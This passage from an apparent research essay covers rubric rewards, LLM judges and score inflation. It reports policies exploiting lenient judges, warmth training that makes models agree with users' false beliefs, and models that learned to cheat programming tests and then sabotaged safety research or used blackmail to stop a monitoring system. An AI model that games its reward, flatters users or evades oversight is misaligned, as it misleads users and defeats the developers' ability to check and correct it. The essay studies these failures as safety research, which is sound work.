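| Intensifier added | "helps" becomes "greatly helps" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "may help" becomes "helps" | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered (harmless) | | 8.4% |
| Formatting changed (harmless) | | 2.9% |

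All seven judges were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made it more certain. The human readers agreed about equally well on both kinds of edit.

The values most at risk are therefore the ones that depend on a few small words, such as honesty about uncertainty and care about the limits of advice. Suppose a rubric gives ten points for expressing appropriate uncertainty, but the judge gives the same mark to "this will help" and "this may help". The criterion then can't favor the second, however many points it's worth. Hedges also add length, and a flat statement may match other criteria more easily. Such a judge would be much better at protecting a value that appears as distinct content, such as an emergency phone number.

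The experiment did not train a policy, tested only one kind of judgment, and used mostly smaller models as judges. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56 percent of the meaningful edits, compared with 9 percent for the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout. Larger judges may do better, but many developers use small ones because training requires so many judgments.

### High marks for nonsense

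Automated essay scoring shows what can happen when writers learn which features a scorer rewards. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. Commercial scoring software gave the results high marks. The software relied on features such as length and uncommon words, which usually accompany good writing when students are trying to write well. Its agreement with human markers on ordinary essays was little evidence of how it would score text that had those features but made no sense.

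Language models understand much of what they read, but a model acting as a judge can still give a high score to an answer that doesn't address the question. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the researchers had paired them with unrelated questions, a mismatch that a person would have noticed from the first line.

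Perelman had to work out what the software rewarded, whereas GRPO can find a judge's weaknesses by trial and error. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies could exploit their judge with answers that stayed on the subject, sounded medical and left out the half of each requirement that the judge didn't check. These answers are harder to spot than Perelman's nonsense essays because nothing in them looks absurd.

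### A five-point scale for grading oneself

In self-reward, the same misunderstanding can affect both an answer and its marks. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a rubric that starts at zero and adds a point for each of the following:

- The answer is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete or partly irrelevant.
- It addresses a substantial part of the question.
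- It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
- It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and is direct, comprehensive, well organized and helpful.
- It is perfectly tailored to the question, contains nothing extraneous, reflects expert knowledge and is engaging.

None of the five points explicitly requires the answer to be true or safe. "Expert knowledge" comes closest to requiring accuracy, but a model that fails to recognize its own mistake will usually judge that the answer reflects expert knowledge. An answer with excess material loses only the fifth point, while coverage helps it earn the second and fourth.

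The team first trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the best answer with the worst, and trained the model to prefer the best. They repeated the process once with the improved model as both writer and judge. GPT-4 then compared answers from successive versions. It preferred the second version to the first by 55.5 percent to 11.7 percent, and the third to the second by 47.7 percent to 12.5 percent, with the rest ties. The model's scores also became more consistent with human rankings.

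Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. This fits self-reward, since a model can often detect poor organization in its own answer but may be unable to detect an error in its reasoning. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) used the same five-point rubric with a later method.

### Self-reward with physicians' criteria

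Later systems replaced the single scale with more specific criteria. In Moonshot's Kimi K2, the model compared pairs of answers against a limited set of rubrics. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) instead had the policy grade each answer one criterion at a time, using criteria that physicians had written for that conversation, about 11 on average. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 hard ones, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the outside judge.

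Their comparison separates having a copy of the policy as judge from letting the judge change along with the policy:

| Model | Score on hard conversations |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a fixed copy of itself as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with the current policy as judge | 0.486 to 0.500 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 0.462 |

Letting the judge change did no harm by this measure and seems to have helped. GPT-4.1 took no part in the training, so most of the gain can't have come from quirks unique to Qwen's marking. The physicians' criteria probably limited the damage a biased judge could do, since it is harder to misjudge whether an answer recommends a specific test than whether it is "impeccably tailored". But the evaluation used the same kind of criteria as the training, so it can't show what happened to qualities those criteria omit.

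The answers did become less concise, clear and readable, all qualities that the criteria covered, and they grew until they reached the length limit. The policy improved most in completeness and in responding to the context of the conversation. Self-reward thus produced much the same trade-off as training with a separate judge, even though the physicians' criteria include penalties.

Before training, Qwen scored its own answers on the hard conversations at 0.288, nearly twice GPT-4.1's score of 0.147. A bias toward its own answers may explain part of the difference, but Kimi K2 scored the same answers at 0.250, so most of it looks like general leniency. Ye and colleagues found that weaker judges tended to give higher scores.

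### Do judges favor their own answers?

To separate favoritism from leniency, researchers compare how a judge treats its own mistakes with how it treats other models' mistakes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with criteria that software can check, such as a ban on commas or whether a program passes a test. For each of 12 judges they calculated

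$$\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no favoritism. On computer programs, most judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was right about 97 percent of the criteria, so this is a ratio between small error rates, but the pattern is still worrying for self-reward. A programmer who misunderstands a task tends to write a faulty program and then miss the fault when checking it. A model may do the same, though the experiment doesn't establish that this causes the favoritism. On simple instructions, all but one of the ratios were above 1, though only two were clearly above it.

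On HealthBench criteria, which leave more to judgment, GPT-5 was about one and a half times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but five of the 12 judges were less likely to pass their own. Favoritism changed a model's overall score by up to 10 points out of 100. It was stronger for criteria that penalize faults than for those that reward merits, and stronger for communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy. Training rubrics already contain few penalties for faults, and a policy that judges itself may apply them too leniently.

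Ansari and colleagues found that newer models favor their own answers more consistently. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favored their own answers, with or without a rubric. Telling them which model had written each answer reduced the effect slightly, so the bias doesn't depend on being told who wrote what. The ranking format may have contributed, since Pombal and colleagues found that judges favored themselves much more when comparing answers side by side than when marking answers against criteria.

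Rubrics can reduce favoritism without removing it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a structured evaluation on several dimensions reduced favoritism by 31.5 percent on average. However, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more favoritism when a judge marked one criterion at a time, which is the remedy for halo, than when it saw the whole list.

These experiments don't quite measure the risk in self-reward, where every answer in a group comes from the same model. If the policy added half a point to everything it wrote, GRPO would cancel the bonus, so the harm comes from favoring some of its own answers over others. According to Ansari and colleagues, earlier research found that judges tend to overrate text they find highly predictable. A self-judging policy with this tendency would reward its most typical answers and pass over unusual ones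 that might be better.

### Correcting errors or entrenching them

The extreme case is a policy whose reward is simply how probable it finds its own answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a method of this kind, which uses no written rubric. In each round, training tries to make the change in two answers' relative log-probability equal to the existing difference between them. If a round succeeds exactly, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old:

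$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^2$$

Here π is the probability of answer y to prompt x, and t is the round. Suppose a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. The first answer's probability rises to 69 percent after one round, 84 percent after two and 96 percent after three. The same procedure therefore corrects most of the model's errors if the initially more common answer is right, but makes the error nearly permanent if that answer is wrong.

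A rubric can break this circle if it makes the model judge differently from how it writes. A model may omit warning signs from most of its answers and still, when a criterion covers them, identify the one answer in sixteen that mentions them. Training then makes the rare behavior common. Self-reward corrects errors that the model makes only when writing, not those it also makes when judging, such as Gemma's preference for sycophantic answers.

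Ye and colleagues found little sign that the judge itself deteriorated. Qwen's agreement with physicians' marks on a set of medical answers was 0.670 before training and 0.675 after training with a fixed judge. Agreement did not decline in the self-rewarding runs either, and moved roughly in step with the length of the answers. But the training runs with GPT-4o-mini showed that a policy can exploit a judge that hasn't deteriorated. Stable agreement on a fixed set of answers can't rule out the same problem in self-reward, because the policy's newest answers are the most likely to contain whatever its judge overlooks.

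Judgments from outside the model can provide corrections it could not make itself, but they don't always help. Ye and colleagues added 1,000 judgments by GPT-4.1 to the training data so that the policy practiced judging as well as answering. A smaller policy, Qwen3-8B, improved from 0.354 to 0.380 on the hard conversations, as scored by Qwen3-32B, before its training collapsed and it produced repetitive text. The larger policy got worse, and the team suspects that practice in judging interfered with learning to answer.

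## Does a trained criterion become a general value or a local habit?

A model that has learned a criterion correctly may still apply it only to questions like those in its training. Suppose a rubric for medical questions rewards the model for stating how confident it is, because the developer wants it to be honest about uncertainty. After training, the model might state its confidence only on medical questions. It might also state it on questions about tax law or a bug in a program, as the developer wanted. Or it might begin every answer, even the answer to 7 × 8, with a warning that it could be wrong.

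The training score rises in all three cases. To tell them apart, a developer can train two copies of a model on rubrics that differ only in this criterion, then compare the copies on three sets of new questions, using a different judge and different criteria from those in training.

| Result of training | Medical questions | Uncertain questions on other subjects | Questions with obvious answers |
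|---|---|---|---|
| Local habit | States its confidence | No change | No change |
| Intended value | States its confidence | States its confidence | No change |
| Something else | States its confidence | May or may not change | Adds needless doubt |

Few experiments with rubric rewards cover all three sets. Education researchers have long used a version of the middle one, checking whether pupils' gains extend beyond the test they prepared for. Experiments with other kinds of training have found side effects like those in the last column.

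### Audit tests in schools

When a school is under strong pressure to raise scores, its results can improve more than its pupils' knowledge, which researchers call score inflation. They usually look for it with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that has few consequences, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. Koretz (2015) explains in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* that any test covers only a sample of a subject, so pupils who have learned the subject should also improve on another sample. If they improve much more on the high-stakes test, some of the gain is probably specific to that test.

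Koretz treats a test score as a weighted combination of many elements of performance, and knowledge of the subject as another combination with different weights. Suppose fractions, percentages and geometry are equally important, but the test covers only fractions and percentages. A school moves lessons away from geometry, and its pupils gain 10 points on each tested topic and lose 10 on geometry. Their test score rises by 10, but their knowledge rises by only (10 + 10 − 10)/3 = 3.3. Koretz calls this reallocation. It inflates scores even if every mark is accurate, much as a rubric can reward worse answers even if the judge applies it correctly.

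Coaching, by contrast, makes the marks themselves misleading. One test-preparation book for Massachusetts suggested memorizing common sets of whole-number sides for right triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5. Pupils who do this can earn marks on Pythagorean theorem questions without understanding the theorem. Similarly, a policy that learns which half of a criterion its judge checks can score well without meeting the other half.

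*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports the first empirical study of score inflation, conducted in a large, poor urban school district. The district had replaced one commercial test with another after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's mathematics results in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national median for third graders in spring and 0.1 is one month of schooling.

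| Year | Test | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last official year | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

On the old test, the 1990 pupils were about four months behind those of 1986, although the official scores made schools appear to have recovered from the change of test. After adjustment for newer national norms, the 1990 pupils' results on the old test were six months below their scores on the new one.

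To check whether pupils had tried less hard because the test didn't count, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind. Scores stayed within a month of the official ones, so low effort doesn't explain the difference. The pupils also hadn't just memorized particular questions, because their learning carried over to new questions in the familiar style. It carried over much less to a different test of the same subject.

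The reading results were less consistent, and by one comparison the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990. *Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes that high stakes inflate scores. It calls the evidence "less than abundant" and notes that the district and its tests are unidentified.

### How much of the gain carries over

Later studies used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a low-stakes test given to samples of American pupils, as the audit. In the early 1990s Kentucky began rewarding and sanctioning schools according to scores on a new state test. Koretz reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test but not at all on NAEP. After three years, mathematics gains were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Kentucky's legislature required the state test to follow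 NAEP's framework, so a difference in content is a less likely explanation for the gap. The state test also relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, so avoiding multiple choice was not enough to prevent score inflation.

Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that Kentucky's teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

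Some of the improvement in Texas was real. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth graders in 1994 and 1998. Reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 over a slightly earlier period, well above the national increase, though gains on the state test were still much larger.

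Recent differences are smaller. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared hundreds of two-year trends on state tests with NAEP trends from 2009 to 2024. State scores rose an average of 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. After correcting for measurement error, they estimate that the two sets of trends correlate at between 0.74 and 0.83, so states that improved more on their own tests tended to improve more on NAEP too. An audit can find that almost none of a gain carries over, as in Kentucky reading, or that much of it does.

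Koretz attributes score inflation largely to predictable tests. One New York standard required eighth graders to apply percentages to problems such as tax, interest and sale prices. Over five years the state set 12 questions on it, and 11 followed one of two patterns, so a teacher could drill pupils on just those two. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, found that pupils in three states did better on questions about standards that had taken up a larger share of earlier tests. A policy that trains for hundreds of steps with one judge and one style of rubric faces an even more predictable test.

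### Parallel forms and audits for a policy

Evaluations of rubric-trained policies often use new prompts but the same kind of rubric, so they resemble the parallel form more than the audit. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) distinguishes consistency across the tasks and raters of one assessment from transfer to tasks that represent the wider subject. Only transfer would suggest that a policy has learned a value. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came closer to an audit because it used physicians' criteria that were not part of training, and the policy trained on a weighted sum did badly on them.

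The self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues used to track how far a policy's ordinary answers had moved toward rubric-guided ones, is also closer to another version of the same test. It follows their panel's scores closely enough to help decide when to stop training. Across three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have given a panel score at most 0.13 percent below the best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent below when stopping at the highest training reward. The gap doesn't merely track answer length, since answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

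But the gap can close while a model loses qualities its developer cares about. In medical training with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric mostly preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's.

A closing gap also doesn't show that the model has learned a new ability, because untrained models with the criteria in their prompts outscored every trained policy tested without them. Training mainly changed what the model did without being told. That is a reasonable part of what people mean by a value, but the 300 test prompts in each subject came from the same collections as the training prompts, so they don't show whether the habit spreads to other subjects. A developer could test this by measuring the gap on prompts about tax or history, with and without one general criterion, such as stating how sure an answer is. If medical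 training had narrowed the gap there too, the habit would have spread beyond medicine.

Gaebler and colleagues found that their models' political lean shifted on topics left out of training. This is the best evidence so far that a rubric can teach something general, though the models only imitated selected answers.

### Warmth that spreads into agreement

Training can also change a quality that the developer meant to leave alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied character training, which tries to give a model a particular personality or manner. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 model responses from real conversations to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites.

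Four sets of questions with checkable answers covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 35 percent of questions, depending on the set. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The difference depended on what else the user said:

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
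|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one of the team's examples, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees. The errors were most common where a correction might seem unkind, so the models seem to have learned something closer to "avoid upsetting people" than to "use a friendly tone".

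Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and the models' error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length still left a difference of 7 points. All but the smallest model kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who ran only those checks would have missed the problem.

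This loss doesn't fit the omission argument, in which models gain listed qualities at the expense of unlisted ones. The answers became shorter, and the training examples were meant to be as accurate as the originals, though the team checked only a sample of 50. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing in which warmth and honesty often conflict, or from human raters who reward warmth over correctness. If so, training for one quality can weaken the other even when no training example sacrifices one for the other.

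The study did not use rubric rewards, so it is only an analogy. A rubric could score accuracy alongside warmth, which might prevent the loss. But a rubric that rewards an empathetic tone and has no item on correcting the user could well strengthen the same association. Reinforcement learning might enlarge the effect, because the policy could learn to give agreeable answers that a judge wrongly scores as warm.

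### From cheating on tests to wider misbehavior

Training can have unintended effects much broader than a loss of accuracy. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose automatic tests were easy to cheat. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. When narrow training leads to general misbehavior like this, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

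Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems. The tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would usually fail. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and its instructions included hints about these tricks. The researchers then measured misbehavior in simulated conversations and in two staged situations, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Misbehavior rose as the models learned to cheat, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

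A change to the instructions prevented most of the spread. In some runs, the model trained with a prompt stating that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case. These models still learned to cheat, but afterwards they misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, but Jose and Stastny cite another replication in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

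The reward was the same with and without the permission, and the models learned to cheat either way, so the reward alone doesn't determine how the training generalizes. A likely explanation is that cheating against a developer's wishes is linked to other kinds of disobedience, so training that makes one more probable makes the others more probable too, whereas permitted cheating is consistent with following instructions. Askell and colleagues worry that a narrow rule could teach a model to protect itself. This would depend on a similar mechanism, so the experiments make the worry more plausible, though they don't test it directly.

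Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where higher scores mean worse behavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary cheating runs.

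The documents worked better when they created a new association. In another experiment, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those positions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more reliably than they can override one the model already has. Asking a model what it thinks of a criterion is therefore a poor way to predict what training on that criterion will do.

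The rewards in these experiments came from program tests, not rubrics. Rubric training may carry less of this risk when a policy earns false credit by padding an answer or stating half of a required fact, because neither looks much like deliberate cheating. A closer parallel would be a model that judges its own answer and passes it while recognizing that the answer fails the criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues measured false credit in detail but did not test whether their policies misbehaved on unrelated tasks.

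### Behavior that depends on a cue

A model can also learn a broad change that appears only in situations resembling its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 percent were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest were harmless and had no fish. The model then gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions. But when a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with none for a road trip.

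The same happened with code. When 20 percent of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to general questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate was 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for the answer in a programming format, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

Telling the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable can leave a cue of this kind too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for them. After training on answers it wrote itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 percent of the time when given the same instruction. The rate was 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. The model trained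 on its own answers showed no misalignment under a similar but harmless instruction or one with the opposite meaning, so the permission limited where the misbehavior appeared without fully removing it.

Given these results, a developer whose audit finds no side effects on ordinary questions should repeat those questions in the format and vocabulary of the training prompts. To check whether good behavior generalizes, the developer should use prompts that don't resemble the training prompts. For example, if a policy trained on long clinical questions is careful about uncertainty, the developer should see whether it stays careful when a worried parent types one line with no medical terms. Dubiński and colleagues studied bad behavior taught by fine-tuning, so it is still uncertain whether good behavior trained with rubrics depends on cues in the same way.

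### What later training leaves in place

Later training can also weaken a trained habit. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o entirely on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The second stage almost eliminated harmful answers to ordinary questions. Harmful answers were still about ten times as common with the programming format as with ordinary questions, though they made up less than half a percent of answers. A developer who compared the model before and after the second stage on standard questions would see the problem almost disappear.

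Good behavior can also fade. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study in which Korbak and colleagues trained models on material about aligned behavior before the usual final stages of training. The benefits often did not last through those stages and did not extend to more realistic tests. They also cite a study by Khursheed and colleagues, who used conversations based on a constitution to limit the misalignment that came from training a model only to be helpful. Adding invented documents to the conversations did not improve results further, and the resulting models misbehaved more in response to particular cues.

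None of these studies tracks a value taught by a rubric through to a finished model. Whether such a value lasts matters for systems such as DeepSeek-V4, whose final model learns by imitating specialist models. A specialist may be honest about uncertainty in its own subject, but the final model learns this honesty only if the examples it imitates show it. An audit of the specialist can't show how the final model will behave, so the developer has to repeat the audit after the last stage of training.

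## Can a revised rubric stop the loss?

A developer who sees a model getting worse can rewrite the rubric. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried hiding some criteria at random, adding new ones during training, and attacking a rubric to find its weaknesses before training starts. These changes mostly improved results in the researchers' own experiments. Protecting a value that nobody thought to list is harder, and it matters most, because a developer who already knows which value is at risk can add it to the rubric.

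### Hiding criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, start from the observation that large rubric collections repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized". A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn that point on every prompt, whatever the answer says. Their remedy borrows from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that it can't depend on any one of them. At each training step:

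1. The judge marks every answer to a prompt on every criterion.
2. The program removes a random fraction f of the criteria, always leaving at least three.
3. Each answer's reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that it meets.
4. All sixteen answers to a prompt lose the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. The next step draws a new selection.

Write w for a criterion's weight and δ for the gap between an answer's mark and the group's average mark. If dropout removes each criterion independently, an answer's lead over its group has

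$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two answers each lead by 6 points, one through a single criterion and the other through six criteria worth a point each. With f at one half, both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and 1.2 for the second. The noisier signal for the first answer may slow the learning of tricks aimed at one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

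Under the same formula, dropout on average only shrinks each lead, and GRPO cancels that shrinkage when it divides by the spread. Hiding some criteria also never rewards a quality that has no criterion, because that quality has no term in the sum.

The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on two benchmarks whose criteria did not appear in the training rubrics. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters.

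| Criteria hidden | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the loss smaller but did not stop it. With half the criteria hidden, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, hiding 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none. Almost every setting had only one run, so the smaller differences could be luck. In science, stopping at the best checkpoint would have preserved far more of the score than dropout did, but a developer can find that checkpoint only with an evaluation separate from the training.

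Dropout is less effective when the rubric contains duplicate criteria. If three criteria repeat one requirement and dropout hides each independently half the time, at least one remains 87.5 percent of the time. Block Dropout instead hides similar criteria together, and it raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The experiments also cast doubt on POW3R, which shifts weight toward criteria on which a policy's answers differ. In medicine, it scored 27.0 in the late period, while fixed weights scored 28.2. Yang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on POW3R, suggest that it concentrates pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to game. They tested a simplified version, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier gains.

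### Rotating the test

Testing bodies write new questions each year for a similar reason, to stop pupils from memorizing answers. Koretz's research suggests that this achieves little if the new questions resemble the old ones. In the urban district that changed its test, gains carried over to new questions in the same style but much less to a different test.

NAEP, the national test that researchers use to check state results, goes further by giving each pupil a small part of a large pool of questions. The test can cover much more of the subject than one pupil could in a sitting, and drilling a few question types gains little. State scores have often risen faster than NAEP scores, as one would expect if NAEP is harder to prepare for. But NAEP also carries few consequences for schools, so sampling may not be the only reason its scores are less prone to inflation.

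Rubric Dropout resembles the weaker practice more than the stronger one. Its medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, so a policy trained on the same prompt a few times will be scored on most of them. A method closer to NAEP's would draw the criteria for each score from a much larger pool of several kinds. That would cover more values, but only those someone wrote into the pool.

### Adding criteria as faults appear

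A rubric writer may fail to foresee a fault that they would recognize in an answer. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a model write new criteria throughout training. At each step, this model compares eight pairs of answers to a prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a control, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. The model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. The system then removes duplicates and adds about eight of these criteria to the rubric before scoring the answers.

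In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another adds that the white solid that forms dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both answers get full marks until someone compares them.

Rezaei and colleagues also bound the error from an incomplete rubric. If true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, then

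$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert\le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\,\text{missing}}|w_k|$$

Here g is the direction in which training pushes the policy's parameters, and the square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to those parameters. The error in g is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a true criterion that was missing lowers the limit. The team presents the method as a step toward lowering that limit, not as a way to recover every true criterion. Sadler would reject the starting assumption, because he thinks no list of criteria can fully define quality.

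The method worked better than fixed rubrics written by people. On AlpacaEval, the policy's win rate rose from 46.4 to 55.0 percent, and from 28.0 to 30.4 percent after adjustment for length. Adding one fixed set of general requirements to every rubric gave 44.4 percent, and drawing new criteria from single answers instead of pairs gave 48.1 percent. One of the new criteria was that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". A model wrote this criterion without anyone having foreseen the need for it, and it targets a fault close to the one Mahmoud and colleagues found in their medical policy.

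Online elicitation can protect an unlisted value only if the value shows up as a difference between two answers. The choice of control therefore ought to matter. If the policy has lost a quality gradually, the original model's answers will still show it, but the policy from one step earlier will have lost nearly as much of it as the current one. The two controls gave similar benchmark scores, but those benchmarks don't track the slow loss of a particular value.

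*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to train a model that searches the web and writes long reports. The rubric writer, also a model, receives the search results and adds penalties as well as rewards. When the team trained on a single request for a survey paper, some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The rubric writer added a penalty for irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer. Over longer training, evolving rubrics produced scores up to 2 points higher than the initial rubrics alone, and the gap widened as training continued. The method also worked when Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. Reinforcement learning then raised scores by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when OpenAI models filled those roles.

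To keep the rubric short, the system discards added criteria on which every answer gets the same score. For example, it drops an added honesty criterion if all the answers are honest. That criterion had no effect on training at that point, but if the policy later starts to invent sources, nothing penalizes this until the writer detects it. The system never discards the initial criteria, so a developer can protect a known value by including it among them.

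Criteria can also drift when the model that writes the rubric is also being trained. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the policy against each other at every step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) chooses which of the two to train based on how informative the rewards are, and reports more specific and checkable criteria. *ARCO* (2026) penalizes the writer for departing from its original language, because the writer could otherwise do well in training by producing meaningless criteria. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops in such systems. A value could gradually disappear from the rubric without anyone deciding to remove it.

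### Putting the best answers in the right order

The repairs so far treat all errors in a reward alike. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors among the best answers cause most of the damage. They start from the standard result that if training maximizes a reward r minus β times the policy's drift from the original model, the ideal outcome weights each answer's original probability by e^(r/β). Small differences in reward near the top of the scale therefore have large effects.

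Suppose the original model's answers are spread evenly in true quality from 0 to 1, and the reward has the same spread but puts some answers in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of the answer that the reward places at u, the average quality after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

With β at 0.1, the top tenth of answers gets 63 percent of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1 percent. A perfect reward raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.90. Reversing the reward's ranking of the worst half of answers leaves the average at 0.90, but reversing its ranking of the best half lowers the average to 0.60.

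The theory predicts where mistakes do harm, but it is a poor model of a rubric that leaves out a criterion. It assumes that all answers of the same true quality get the same reward, but a rubric that omits accuracy rewards a thorough but careless answer more than an equally good one that is brief and careful.

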